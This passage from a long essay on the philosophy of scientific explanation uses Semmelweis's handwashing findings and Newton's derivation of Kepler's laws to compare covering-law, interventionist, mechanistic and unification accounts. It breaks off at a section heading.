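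Semmelweis therefore also compared the same month in different years. In the doctors' clinic, 20.8% of the women died in January 1842, but only 3.2% in January 1847. Every calendar month had low mortality in some years and high mortality in others. Mortality still varied with the season, and Stang and colleagues estimate that the risk of death was twice as high at its mid-December peak as at its lowest point. Semmelweis later explained this by the students' timetable. In winter there were more students, and they practised surgery on corpses before the afternoon ward round. In summer they practised after the round because of the heat.

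Other doctors blamed overcrowding. But the midwives' clinic was often the more crowded, because women knew the reputation of the doctors' clinic and tried to avoid it. Semmelweis also used ten tables to argue that, within the doctors' clinic, deaths did not rise and fall with the number of births. January 1846 was the busiest of the 76 months he examined, with 336 births, but 24 quieter months had higher death rates. Scholl thinks editors cut most of these tables because they did not understand the argument. Semmelweis's conclusion may be wrong, though. Stang and colleagues looked at periods without mass transfers and found that crowded months had higher death rates in both clinics.

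The remaining hypotheses were easier to test. A commission in 1846 blamed foreign students, bad ventilation and dirty linen, according to *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times*. The authorities had also made the two clinics exchange wards, but "deaths followed the first clinic into the ward of the second", wrote Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg, in an 1849 article cited in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020). So the cause was not in the building. Semmelweis had the women in the doctors' clinic give birth on their sides, as they did in the midwives' clinic, but this made no difference. Some people thought that the priest who brought the last rites terrified the patients by walking through the doctors' clinic ringing a bell. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) describes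 how Semmelweis asked him to take another route without the bell, but this made no difference either.

### Kolletschka's death and the chlorine

In March 1847 Jakob Kolletschka, a professor of forensic medicine and a friend of Semmelweis, died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. The autopsy on his body revealed the same changes as in women who had died of childbed fever. If a man could die of this disease, childbirth could not be essential to it. Semmelweis concluded that the scalpel had carried "cadaverous particles" into Kolletschka's blood, and that the hands of doctors and students carried them into the blood of women in labour. Students often came straight from the dissecting room to examine patients, whereas the midwives performed no autopsies.

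This hypothesis accounted for several other puzzles. Women who gave birth in the street on the way to the hospital seldom fell ill, and nobody had examined them during labour. Women who spent days in the first stage of labour nearly always fell ill in the doctors' clinic, but not in the midwives'. Semmelweis estimated that three days in that stage meant at least 30 examinations. Finally, the death rate had typically been below 1% before 1823, when the hospital introduced pathological anatomy and the rate reached 7.5%.

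In mid-May 1847 Semmelweis made everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution before entering the ward. The death rate fell from 18.3% in April and 12.2% in May to 2.2% in June, and no woman died in March or August 1848. Stang and colleagues calculate a rate of 2.0% (122 of 6,189 women) from June 1847 to February 1849, compared with 11.3% (2,117 of 18,793) from July 1840 to October 1846.

In the autumn, a woman with an infected cancer of the uterus lay in the bed where ward rounds began, and 11 of the 12 women whom the staff examined after her developed childbed fever. Semmelweis then ordered the staff to wash between patients too, and widened his hypothesis from corpses to any decaying animal matter.

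The textbook version also leaves out that the death rate had already fallen to 4.9% from November 1846 to March 1847, before anyone washed in chlorine. Semmelweis attributed the fall to Franz Breit, who had replaced him as assistant and who, like his students, rarely went to autopsies. The hospital had also restricted examinations that winter. Semmelweis, who dissected corpses nearly every morning, returned on 20 March, and in April the rate rose to 18.3%. He explained the fall only after it had happened, but his explanation fits well, and he blamed no one more than himself.

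Semmelweis had more trouble explaining the later figures. In 1854 the rate in the doctors' clinic was 9.1%, although the rule about chlorine was still in force. He suspected that his successors had let the students ignore it. That may be true, but the rate in the midwives' clinic also rose, to 6.2%, so careless students can hardly be the whole explanation.

Semmelweis had found a factor whose removal greatly reduced deaths, but not the agent responsible. About thirty years later, Louis Pasteur grew *Streptococcus* bacteria from the blood of a woman with childbed fever. Decaying matter is harmless without such bacteria, so Semmelweis's general claim about it was false. Under the covering-law model, which requires true premises, a deduction from that claim explains nothing. Yet Semmelweis seems to have explained something about the deaths in Vienna.

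### The method of difference

In his treatise on logic, Mill called the reasoning behind such experiments the method of difference. We compare a case in which something happens with a case in which it does not. If the two cases differ in only one other circumstance, that circumstance is the effect, the cause, or a necessary part of the cause. In an experiment we produce the difference ourselves beforehand, so it cannot be the effect. Semmelweis had probably not learned the method from Mill, but he argued in the same way, insisting that the clinic had changed nothing else after the washing began that could have lowered the death rate.

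Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, objected that no two cases ever differ in only one respect. In *Inference to the Best Explanation in the Catch-22* (2014), Scholl answers with the example of a badly wired house, where any light switch turns on every lamp. You can test the switch in your room without knowing how many others there are, by leaving it alone for a while and counting how often the lamp comes on anyway. This count covers unknown causes as well as known ones. If the lamp almost never comes on during that time, but does when you flip your switch, the switch is very probably a cause.

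By this reasoning, Semmelweis had to show that long spells with few deaths were rare without chlorine. Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, asked whether the clinic had ever had seven equally good months before. It had had at least three, from July to September 1843, when only 9 of 605 women died there. An editorial in the *Gazette médicale de Paris* made the same objection in 1850, that the fall in deaths after the washing began might have had another cause. Kadar and Croft think this was the main reason doctors rejected Semmelweis's theory. Tulodziecki (2013), in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, argues instead that he was a much worse reasoner than philosophers have supposed, which would make the rejection less puzzling. The objection was fair in 1847 but became weaker with every good month. From 1841 to 1846 the yearly death rate in the doctors' clinic never fell below 6.9%, but after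 the washing began the rate stayed near 2% for 21 months.

One could also compare the two clinics over the same period. The hospital assigned women by the day of the week, with three days for the midwives' clinic and four for the doctors'. *Semmelweis's methodology from the modern stand-point* calls this randomization in effect, though not a randomized trial. However, healthy women who knew the schedule could wait for a safer day, so the women in the doctors' clinic may have been weaker on arrival. Stang and colleagues could not correct for this because nobody had recorded the women's health. This problem affects the comparison between April and June 1847 much less, because both groups of women used the same clinic and its reputation could hardly have recovered in two months.

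### Why this clinic and not the other

Semmelweis asked why more women died of childbed fever in one clinic than in the other, rather than why women die of it at all. Lipton called the two sides of such a question the fact and the foil. On his account, a good answer cites something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the history of the foil. Contact with corpses meets this condition because it occurred in only one clinic. Even if crowding killed women, it would not meet the condition, because both clinics were crowded.

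A different foil can call for a different explanation. Suppose the same student examined two women on the same afternoon and only one fell ill. His visit to the dissecting room cannot explain why only one did, but a difference in the length of their labours might. Autopsies also cannot explain why 2.8% of the women in the midwives' clinic died in 1846 when none need have died.

Contrasts also help explain unlikely events, which Hempel's account of statistical explanation leaves out. Dirty hands never made death probable. Even in the worst month on record, December 1842, 31% of the women in the doctors' clinic died. The philosopher Michael Scriven gave a similar example, paresis, a form of paralysis and dementia that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, most of whom never get it. Scriven thought that syphilis still explains why a man has paresis. Hempel denied this, since the infection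 gives no reason to expect paresis. Scriven is clearly right if the question is why this man has paresis when his uninfected neighbour doesn't, but Hempel is right if the question is why he has it when most other people with syphilis don't.

### Causes as things one could change

James Woodward, an American philosopher, developed the idea behind such experiments into a theory of explanation in *Making Things Happen* (2003). His view is called interventionism. Roughly, *X* is a cause of *Y* if there is a possible intervention on *X* that would change *Y*, or the probability of *Y*, while other relevant factors stay fixed at some value. Woodward's conditions for an intervention are strict:

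- It changes *X*.
- While it lasts, it alone determines *X*, and the usual causes of *X* have no influence.
- It affects *Y* only through *X*, if at all.
- It does not tend to occur together with other causes of *Y* that bypass *X*.

The definition uses the word "cause" to say what a cause is. Woodward admitted that it does not reduce causation to something simpler, but denied that it is viciously circular. To check whether washing is an intervention on the state of students' hands, we need to know about other causal relations, but not whether dirty hands cause fever.

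On this view, an explanation has to let us answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", which are about how the outcome would have changed if the factors it cites had been different. Semmelweis could answer several of these correctly, such as that far fewer women would have died if the students had washed in chlorine in 1846 or had stayed away from autopsies. He would have been wrong about others, because sterilised matter from a corpse would not have caused the fever, and an attendant with clean hands can still spread streptococci from his throat.

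The condition that an intervention may affect *Y* only through *X* is the hardest to satisfy. Scholl imagines a case in which traces of chlorine on the doctors' hands cured the women. Washing would then have lowered the death rate for a reason unrelated to corpses. Scholl thinks the clinic's results could not rule this out. But the winter of 1846–47 is some evidence against it, because deaths fell when the staff kept away from corpses, before anyone was using chlorine.

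### The steps in between

Some philosophers want an explanation to give the mechanism, the steps by which the cause produces its effect, and not only a factor that makes a difference. In an influential paper of 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described mechanisms as entities and activities organized so that they regularly produce certain changes. Here the steps would be that matter from a corpse sticks to a student's hand, the hand carries it into the birth canal, and it enters the blood, which carries it round the body.

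Critics doubted several of these steps. Levy did not believe that the tiny amount of material under a fingernail could kill anyone, and others doubted that a healthy woman's uterus had any opening into the blood. Semmelweis tried to answer them with experiments on rabbits, which Hempel and Lipton never mention. He put pus and other infected fluids into the uteruses of nine rabbits, first with a brush and then with a syringe, in case the bristles were making wounds. According to Lynøe and colleagues, seven of the nine had changes like those in the women with childbed fever. The experiments were crude, because the doses were large and, as far as anyone knows, there were no untreated rabbits for comparison.

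Scholl thinks Semmelweis wanted to establish the mechanism. Kadar and Croft think he wanted to answer the charge that the fall in deaths was a coincidence, by showing that decaying matter could produce the disease. The experiments are relevant to both questions, whatever his motive.

Epidemiologists still disagree about whether they need to know a mechanism before they can claim to have found a cause. Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, calls the view that they must know it the "mechanistic stance" and the opposing view the "black box stance". The Vienna case supports the black box stance for saving lives, because waiting for the discovery of the bacteria would have left the students' hands dirty for another thirty years. But knowing the mechanism lets doctors deal with cases Semmelweis never met. Once they knew about streptococci, they could look for them in the throats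 of healthy nurses and kill them with drugs.

### Deductions that explain nothing

Because the covering-law model has no requirements about interventions or mechanisms, three imaginary cases meet its conditions, or seem to, without explaining anything.

The best-known example concerns a flagpole. If the pole has height *h* and the sun stands at an angle *θ* above the horizon, the shadow has length *s* = *h* / tan *θ*. With the sun at 45°, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. Since light travels in straight lines, we can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, and this deduction is a good explanation of the length. We can also use the formula to deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, but nobody thinks the pole is 10 metres high because its shadow is 10 metres long.

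In the second case, a storm usually follows when a barometer's reading falls sharply. If this held without exception, we could deduce the storm from the reading. But the falling reading does not cause the storm. A drop in air pressure causes both, much as the measles virus causes both Koplik spots and the rash.

The American philosopher Henry Kyburg supplied the last case. A man casts a "dissolving spell" on some table salt and puts it in water. All salt under such a spell dissolves in water, so this salt will dissolve. The premises are true and the deduction is valid, but the spell has nothing to do with why the salt dissolves.

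For an interventionist, one thing explains another only if changing the first would change the second. Sawing a metre off the pole shortens its shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip doesn't change the pole. Forcing the barometer's needle down does not bring a storm, and the salt still dissolves without the spell.

Defenders of the covering-law model have replied to each case. Hempel knew of a problem like the flagpole. The formula *T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, relates the period *T* of a simple pendulum to its length *L*, so we can deduce either from the other. He acknowledged that people readily accept that the length explains the period, but not the reverse. He still did not add a condition to exclude the reverse deduction. Such a condition would have had to mention causes, and Hempel wanted to explain causation by laws.

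The Dutch-American philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who did not hold the covering-law view, argued that context determines whether a flagpole's height explains its shadow or the shadow explains the height. In his story, a man builds a tower just high enough for its shadow to reach the terrace where he first declared his love. The man's wish for such a shadow came before the tower and explains its height, although the shadow itself seems to explain it. The story therefore does not show that an ordinary flagpole's shadow explains its height.

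The reply about the barometer is that no law connects its reading with storms, because the connection fails whenever somebody breaks the instrument or pumps air out of the room. This is true, but it doesn't save Hempel's account of statistical explanation, which needs only a high probability. Salmon had a better answer. If we already know that the air pressure has dropped, the barometer tells us nothing more about the storm:

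*p*(storm, pressure drop · barometer falls) = *p*(storm, pressure drop)

Salmon said that the pressure drop "screens off" the barometer, and that an explanation may not cite a screened-off factor. His approach also rules out the spell, since salt is equally likely to dissolve without it. But it cannot rule out using the shadow to explain the flagpole's height, because the pole and the shadow are each statistically relevant to the other.

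### Whether a cause needs a law

These cases suggest that a law is not enough for an explanation. Scriven argued that it is not even necessary. Suppose a man knocks an inkwell off his desk with his knee. He can explain the stain on the carpet by saying that his knee hit the desk, even if he knows no law about knees and inkwells. Hempel answered that anyone who says the knock caused the stain implicitly claims that some law connects such knocks with such spills. Without that claim, the man would only be saying that one thing happened and then another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* calls this the "hidden structure" argument.

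The hidden law is hard to state. "Inkwells tip over when knees hit desks" is false, and the true law, if there is one, would mention forces, friction and the shape of the inkwell, which the man knows nothing about. The American philosopher Donald Davidson accepted this but still thought that there must be a law. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of the *Times* causes a disaster reported on page 13 of the *Tribune*. No law connects events reported on page 5 of the *Times* with events reported on page 13 of the *Tribune*. Davidson argued that laws connect events only under certain descriptions, and that a person can know that one event caused another without knowing the descriptions needed to state the law.

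In *Causality and Determination*, her 1971 inaugural lecture at Cambridge, Elizabeth Anscombe denied that causation requires a law. She argued that an effect comes from its cause, but that this does not imply the same cause would always have the same effect. For example, if a man has met only one person with a certain disease and then catches it, we know where he got it. But if he had asked a doctor beforehand whether he would catch it, the doctor could only have said that he might.

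The same was true of the women in Vienna. After examining the woman with cancer, the staff examined twelve other patients, and eleven of them fell ill. Semmelweis could say what had infected the eleven but not why the twelfth escaped. A follower of Davidson can reply that some law, perhaps one about her immune system, would distinguish her from the others. Such a law may well exist, but Semmelweis's explanation did not depend on it, so it is hard to see what the law contributed.

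Woodward takes a position in between, thinking that explanations need generalizations but that these only have to hold under some range of interventions. Biologists explain a great deal with Mendel's rule that each of a parent's two copies of a gene has an even chance of entering a sperm or egg cell, even though the rule has known exceptions. "Washing in chlorine lowers deaths from childbed fever" is a similar generalization. It would fail in a hospital where the infection came from somewhere else, and it isn't a law of nature, but it supported the right action in Vienna.

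### When two causes are each enough

It is harder to find a factor that makes a difference when something else would have had the same effect. Hempel discussed a copper rod that lengthens while being heated and stretched at the same time. We can deduce that it lengthened from the law that copper rods lengthen when heated, or from the law that they lengthen when stretched. Hempel called such an event overdetermined. Each explanation ignores one of the two causes, but Hempel argued that whether this makes it incomplete depends on the question. Either explanation is enough if we want to know why the rod lengthened, but explaining why it lengthened by a certain amount requires both causes and a law for their joint effect.

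For small changes, that law is:

Δ*L* = *L* (*α* Δ*T* + *σ* / *E*)

Here *L* is the original length, *α* measures how much copper expands per degree, Δ*T* is the rise in temperature, *σ* is the stretching force per unit area, and *E* measures the stiffness of copper. Heating a one-metre rod by 50 °C lengthens it by about 0.85 millimetres. A pull of 60 newtons per square millimetre adds about 0.5 millimetres, for a total of about 1.35 millimetres.

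Hempel assumed for the sake of argument that the simpler laws were true. Copper rods do not always lengthen when heated, since a rod squeezed hard enough at the same time will get shorter. The law for the joint effect covers that case too, with a negative *σ*.

Interventionists can draw the same distinction as Hempel. If nobody had heated the rod, it would still have lengthened because of the pull, though by less. So in these circumstances the heating affected how much the rod lengthened but not whether it did. It still counts as a cause of the lengthening, because Woodward's definition lets us hold the pull fixed at zero and consider the effect of the heating alone.

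Many women in the doctors' clinic may have been exposed to more than one source of infection. If a woman had 30 examinations, several of them by students who had come from the dissecting room, any one of those students might have been enough to infect her. Persuading one of them to wash would not have saved her, although his hands were as dangerous as the others'. Semmelweis therefore needed every student to wash, and when some grew careless in September 1847, the death rate rose to 4.6%.

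## Kepler's laws and falling bodies: explaining by a more general law

Semmelweis tested his explanation by changing what the students did and counting the deaths. Astronomers cannot change the Sun to see what the planets do, so they rely more on deduction. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler worked out three regularities from observations of the planets:

- Each planet moves in an ellipse, with the Sun at one focus.
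- The line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.
- The square of a planet's period, the time it takes to go round the Sun, is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun.

Around the same time, Galileo found that a body falling from rest covers a distance proportional to the square of the time, so that it falls four times as far in two seconds as in one. In 1687 Isaac Newton deduced all four regularities, at least approximately, from three laws of motion and a law of gravitation. By the law of gravitation, any two bodies attract each other with a force

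*F* = *GMm* / *r*²

where *M* and *m* are their masses, *r* is the distance between their centres, and *G* is the same number everywhere.

### The Moon test

Many people before Newton believed that the heavens had their own laws. Newton had to show that the force that holds the Moon in its orbit also makes stones fall, and he did this by comparing the Moon's acceleration with that of a falling stone.

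A body that moves in a circle at constant speed is still accelerating, because its direction keeps changing. The acceleration points towards the centre and equals 4π²*r* / *T*², where *r* is the radius of the circle and *T* is the period. The Moon is about 3.84 × 10⁸ metres away and takes 27.3 days, or 2.36 × 10⁶ seconds, to go round the Earth. Its acceleration is therefore

*a* = 4π² × (3.84 × 10⁸) / (2.36 × 10⁶)² ≈ 0.0027 m/s²

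The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as a stone on the ground. If the attraction weakens with the square of the distance, it should be 60², or 3,600, times as strong at the ground. Multiplying the Moon's acceleration (0.00272 m/s²) by 3,600 gives about 9.8 m/s², the acceleration of a falling stone. Newton put the same result in terms of distances. In one minute the Moon falls away from a straight path by about 4.9 metres, which is how far a stone falls in one second.

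Newton rejected the idea that two different forces happen to have the same strength, because both would then act on a stone and make it fall twice as fast as it does.

The agreement is slightly closer than it should be, because the Moon's distance is nearer 60.3 times the Earth's radius, which gives 9.9. The extra 0.1 disappears if we allow for the Moon's pull on the Earth, whose mass is about 81 times the Moon's.

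### Deducing Kepler's third law

The deduction is short if we treat the orbits as circles, which they nearly are. Let *M* be the mass of the Sun and *m* the mass of a planet. By Newton's second law of motion, the force on the planet equals its mass times its acceleration:

*GMm* / *r*² = *m* × 4π²*r* / *T*²

The planet's mass cancels, and rearranging gives

*T*² = (4π² / *GM*) × *r*³

The part in brackets is the same for every planet, so the square of the period is proportional to the cube of the distance. Jupiter, for example, is 5.20 times as far from the Sun as the Earth. The cube of 5.20 is about 140.6, and the square root of that is 11.86, which matches the 11.86 years Jupiter takes to orbit the Sun.

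Kepler could not have known what the proportion depended on. According to Newton's formula, it depends on the mass of the central body, so the moons of Jupiter should follow the same rule with a different constant. They do, and their constant is about 1,050 times as large as the planets' because Jupiter has about 1/1,050 of the Sun's mass.

Hempel and Oppenheim pointed out that Galileo's law also follows from Newton's laws, together with the mass and radius of the Earth. Newton's laws give any body near the ground an acceleration *g* = *GM* / *r*², where *M* is the Earth's mass and *r* is its radius. This is about 9.8 m/s², whatever the body's own mass. A body that starts from rest with this constant acceleration falls ½*gt*² in time *t*, as Galileo found.

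### Mill's three ways of explaining a law

In his treatise on logic, Mill distinguished three ways of resolving a law into other laws. One is to resolve the law of a joint effect into the laws of its separate causes. For example, an orbit combines a body's tendency to keep moving in a straight line with its attraction towards the centre. In one second the Moon moves about a kilometre sideways and falls about 1.4 millimetres towards the Earth, and these two motions together keep it in orbit.

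Another way to explain a regularity is to find an intermediate link between cause and effect, as Semmelweis tried to do with his rabbits. Mill's examples include the fact that salt preserves meat. Salt draws water out of meat, and meat does not rot without water. Each of these laws covers more cases than the original, since dried meat keeps without any salt. Knowing the link also helps people find exceptions, because the original regularity fails if either law is counteracted. For instance, some microbes thrive in very salty conditions and turn salted cod pink.

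Mill's remaining way is subsumption, which means gathering several laws into one that covers them all. The Moon test let Newton do this for the fall of stones and the motion of the Moon. In the other two ways, the explained law can have exceptions even when the deeper laws are true. If something stops salt from drawing out water, for example, salted meat may rot although both deeper laws still hold. But the Earth's attraction of stones is the law of gravitation applied to fewer cases, so any exception to it would also be an exception to the law of gravitation.

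Mill cautions that general gravitation does not cause terrestrial gravity, because terrestrial gravity is a case of it. If every body attracts every other, then the Earth attracts stones, since the Earth and stones are bodies. The Earth's pull causes a stone to fall, and the general law is not a further cause of that pull.

Kepler's ellipses depend on the law of gravitation and also on what Mill called collocations, the facts about what exists and where. The law does not imply that there are any planets. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a body moving sideways at 30 kilometres per second follows a nearly circular path. Above about 42 kilometres per second, it would leave along a hyperbola and never return, as the comet Borisov, discovered in 2019, is now doing. Mill observed that a collision, or the resistance of a thin medium in space, could alter the planets' orbits in this way. Planets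 would then no longer move in ellipses, though the law of gravitation would be the same.

### Kepler's laws and Boyle's law

Hempel and Oppenheim accepted that Newton's laws explain Kepler's, but they could not say in general what makes such a deduction explanatory. They described the difficulty in a footnote. Let *K* stand for Kepler's laws and *B* for Boyle's law, which is that the pressure of a gas at a constant temperature is inversely proportional to its volume. The conjunction of the two is a stronger statement than Kepler's laws alone, and Kepler's laws follow from it:

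*K* · *B* ⊢ *K*

Assuming both laws are true, this deduction meets all the conditions of the covering-law model. Yet it explains Kepler's laws only by restating them alongside an irrelevant law about gases. Anyone could "explain" every known regularity the same way, by listing them all.

Hempel and Oppenheim thought a solution would need a criterion for when one law is more comprehensive than another or belongs to a higher level. They had no such criterion, so they limited their formal definition of explanation to particular facts. Philosophers have since proposed several answers.

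### Counting the laws we have to accept

In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, Friedman (1974) argued that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of independent regularities we have to accept without explanation. His main example is the kinetic theory of gases, in which a gas is a crowd of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. If physicists could deduce from this only how the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas are related, Friedman thought, they would have replaced one brute fact with another. But they can also deduce how fast gases diffuse and how much heat it takes to warm them, and the same laws of mechanics yield Kepler's and Galileo's laws, so they have replaced several brute facts with one.

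It is hard to say what counts as one law. The conjunction *K* · *B* looks like two laws written as one, but any law can be split in a similar way. For example, Newton's theory *N* is equivalent to the pair "*K*" and "if *K*, then *N*". Friedman counted only statements that are independently acceptable, meaning that we can have enough evidence to accept one without having enough to accept the other. Observations of Mars support Kepler's laws but not Boyle's law, and experiments with trapped air do the reverse, so *K* · *B* counts as two laws. But our only reason to believe "if *K*, then *N*" may be that we already believe *N*, in which case the pair does not show that Newton's theory is two laws.

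Roche and Sober, in *Explanation = unification?*, reduce Friedman's definition to four conditions. A law *X* explains a law *Y* if and only if:

- *Y* follows from *X*.
- *Y* is acceptable independently of *X*.
- *X* is not equivalent to two statements that are each acceptable independently of *X*.
- *X* has at least two consequences that are acceptable independently of *X* and of each other.

The British philosopher Philip Kitcher showed in 1976 that the third condition is too strict, because some conjunctions do explain. When a gas expands without gaining or losing heat, its pressure falls faster than it would under Boyle's law. Doubling the volume of air this way reduces its pressure to about 38% of its original value, instead of 50%. Physicists explain this with two laws. The first law of thermodynamics implies that the gas loses the energy it uses to push outwards, so it cools. The gas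 law implies that this cooling lowers the pressure further. Each law is acceptable without the other, so their conjunction explains nothing under Friedman's definition. Newton's theory seems to face the same problem, since physicists had evidence for his laws of motion from collisions, which don't involve gravitation.

Roche and Sober repair the definition by requiring every term in the premises to be needed for the conclusion. A term is not needed if we can replace it with any other of the same grammatical type and the conclusion still follows. In the deduction of *K* from *K* · *B*, we could replace "gas" with "cheese" and still deduce Kepler's laws, so the deduction does not count. In Kitcher's example every term is needed. This neatly solves Hempel and Oppenheim's problem, but the solution depends mostly on the requirement of relevance, and it is less clear what the counting adds.

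Roche and Sober's more serious objection to Friedman is that his definition makes explanation depend on what evidence people happen to have. Physicists on a planet covered in thick cloud could discover the law of gravitation in the laboratory and deduce Kepler's laws from it without ever having seen the sky. They would have no separate evidence for Kepler's laws, so by Friedman's definition the law of gravitation would not explain them. It would start to explain them once the clouds parted and someone began observing planets. This seems wrong, since the deduction would be the same before and after.

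Counting possible evidence instead of actual evidence would split too many laws into separate ones. "All planets obey Kepler's laws" is equivalent to "All planets heavier than the Earth obey them" together with "All other planets obey them". Someone could have evidence for either half alone, so the law would count as two. Any law can be divided this way, so by the third condition no law would explain anything.

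### Counting patterns of argument

Kitcher kept the idea of unification but counted patterns of argument instead of laws. A pattern, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is an argument with blanks in it, together with instructions for filling them. A simple version for Newton's theory might be:

1. The force on [body] is [force].
2. The acceleration of any body is the force on it divided by its mass.
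3. So [body] moves along [path].

Physicists can fill the blanks with Mars and the Sun's attraction, or with a stone and the Earth's attraction, and deduce the motion of either. On Kitcher's view, the best set of patterns yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns, and a deduction explains if its pattern belongs to that set. He also required patterns to be stringent, meaning that their instructions must restrict what can go in the blanks. Otherwise the pattern "[*P*] and [*Q*], so [*P*]" would be the best, because it yields any conclusion. The deduction from Kepler's and Boyle's laws follows this pattern, so Kitcher can exclude it.

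Eric Barnes objected that astronomers can use Newton's laws to deduce the planets' positions next year from their positions this year, and can equally deduce this year's positions from next year's. Both deductions use the same laws and the same sorts of facts, so they unify equally well, but we don't think next year's positions explain this year's. Kitcher could have replied that fundamental physics doesn't distinguish between the two directions, but that reply would not account for our ordinary judgments about causes, which he wanted to derive from unification.

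Woodward made a different objection, which Roche and Sober endorse. On Kitcher's account, only one set of patterns can be the best, and nothing outside that set can explain what the set explains. If Einstein's theory of gravitation belongs to the set and Newton's does not, Newton's theory does not explain the orbits at all. It seems more reasonable to say that both theories explain the orbits and Einstein's explains them better. Friedman's definition, unlike Kitcher's account, allows a law to have several explanations at different depths.

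### Laws that describe causes

Unification may be a sign of a good explanation without being what makes it good. Roche and Sober give the example of a red rose and a red fire hydrant. The two colours have separate causes, so the correct explanation does not unify them. On this view, Newton's laws explain Kepler's because they describe what makes the planets move as they do, while Boyle's law describes nothing that affects a planet.

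How well this works depends on what counts as describing a cause. Salmon, who had shown why the barometer does not explain the storm, later required an explanation to trace continuous processes through space and time, such as a moving ball carrying momentum. In Newton's theory, the Sun attracts the Earth across 150 million kilometres with nothing in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if Salmon's requirement is read literally, Newton's theory of gravitation does not count as an explanation. The philosopher Leibniz made a similar complaint in Newton's lifetime, and Newton admitted that he did not know the cause of gravity.

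Gases are a problem for Salmon as well. Nobody can follow 6 × 10²³ molecules as a gas expands into a larger container. Even if someone could, the full history would not show that countless other paths would have led to the same final pressure, and that is a large part of why the gas ends up at that pressure.

Woodward's interventionism seems to do better. It requires a cause to make a difference to its effect, but doesn't require anything to travel between them. By Newton's formula, if the Sun had four times its mass, a planet at the Earth's distance would orbit it in six months. Kepler's laws alone don't imply this, and adding Boyle's law doesn't help. Nobody can add mass to the Sun, but astronomers can compare it with heavier and lighter stars that have planets. Interventionism also answers Barnes, since pushing a planet today would change where it is next year but not where it was last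 year.

Physicists can calculate how the orbits would differ if gravity weakened with the cube of the distance. But no intervention could make gravity behave this way, because an intervention changes one thing while the laws stay the same. An interventionist therefore has to explain why some what-if questions matter even when they involve changes that no intervention could make.

### Newton's theory contradicts Kepler's laws

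Kepler's laws don't strictly follow from Newton's, although all of these accounts assume they do. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that Newton's theory contradicts Kepler's laws, and Karl Popper and Paul Feyerabend later used this to argue against simple accounts of how new theories absorb old ones.

A falling body has a constant acceleration according to Galileo's law, but according to Newton's, its acceleration grows as it gets closer to the Earth's centre. Over a fall of 100 metres, the increase is only about 0.003%, too small for Galileo to have measured. At the height of the International Space Station, about 400 kilometres up, gravity is more than 10% weaker than at the ground.

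Kepler's third law is wrong for a different reason. The planet pulls on the Sun as well, and the exact formula for two bodies is

*T*² = 4π²*r*³ / *G*(*M* + *m*)

The planet's mass no longer cancels. Jupiter's mass, about a thousandth of the Sun's, shortens its period of nearly twelve years by about two days. The planets also attract one another, so none moves in a perfect ellipse.

If Kepler's laws are false as he stated them, they cannot be deduced from true premises, so under the covering-law model nothing explains them. But the corrected law, which includes *M* + *m*, can be explained, and so can the closeness of Kepler's version to it. Kepler's version came so close because the Sun has more than 99.8% of the mass in the solar system. This second explanation depends on a collocation, and it lets astronomers predict that Kepler's version would be inaccurate for two stars of similar mass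 that orbit each other. Hempel accepted in his 1966 textbook that theories usually show older laws to hold only approximately and within a limited range. Friedman also allowed for this when he wrote that gases "approximately" obey the gas law.

The word "approximately" is easy to abuse, because almost any formula is approximately true if we tolerate a large enough error. Newton's theory avoids this problem because physicists can deduce from it the size and direction of the error. In the 1780s Pierre-Simon Laplace used the theory to show that Jupiter had been running ahead of its predicted position, and Saturn behind, because the two planets were pulling on each other.

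Newton's laws, like Kepler's, are not exactly true. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's laws imply, and Einstein's general theory of relativity accounts for the difference. Even if explanations need true premises, Newton's explanation survives with a weaker premise, that bodies very nearly obey his laws when they move slowly and gravity is weak. This is enough to deduce that the planets very nearly obey Kepler's laws. Weakening the premise would not rescue Liebig's explanation of fermentation, because yeast does not ferment sugar by decaying, even approximately.

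### Whether a law explains its own instances

Newton's deduction explains why planets in general obey Kepler's third law, but it is less obvious whether it explains anything about one planet. The philosopher Alston, in *The Place of the Explanation of Particular Facts in Science*, argued that pure science hardly ever explains particular facts. He imagined a research physicist who tells his wife after work that he has explained 250 cases of moisture forming on glasses of ice water. The story is absurd because physicists want to know why moisture forms on cold glasses in general. Alston thought that even Hempel and Oppenheim's thermometer example, which they presented as a particular event, was really an example of a regularity, since nothing in their explanation was specific to one thermometer.

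Alston agreed that doctors, historians and geologists explain particular facts all the time, but he argued that having a law often does not enable them to do so. One reason is the form of laws. If water at normal pressure boils if and only if it has been heated to 212 °F, we know why any given pan of water is boiling. Most laws are weaker. Fire needs oxygen, but an insurance investigator who wants to know why a warehouse burned down learns nothing from being told that it contained oxygen. A spark in a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen produces water, but the water on a laboratory bench may have come from the tap. Many laws also hold only if nothing interferes, and nobody has a complete list of what could interfere.

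Even with an excellent law, people may not know enough about a case to explain it. In the early 1840s astronomers had Newton's laws and good observations of Uranus, but they could not explain why it was drifting from its predicted path. The cause was the pull of Neptune, which nobody discovered until 1846. In other cases people know the relevant factors, but these are too complicated to put together. Alston thought physicists probably could not explain the exact pattern of droplets on a single glass.

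The periods of the planets are unusually well suited to this kind of explanation, because hardly anything affects them except a planet's distance from the Sun and the Sun's mass. Given those two quantities, the formula explains why Jupiter takes nearly twelve years to complete an orbit. It does not explain why Jupiter is at that distance. For that, astronomers need a history of how the solar system formed.

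### Deductions that explain without causes

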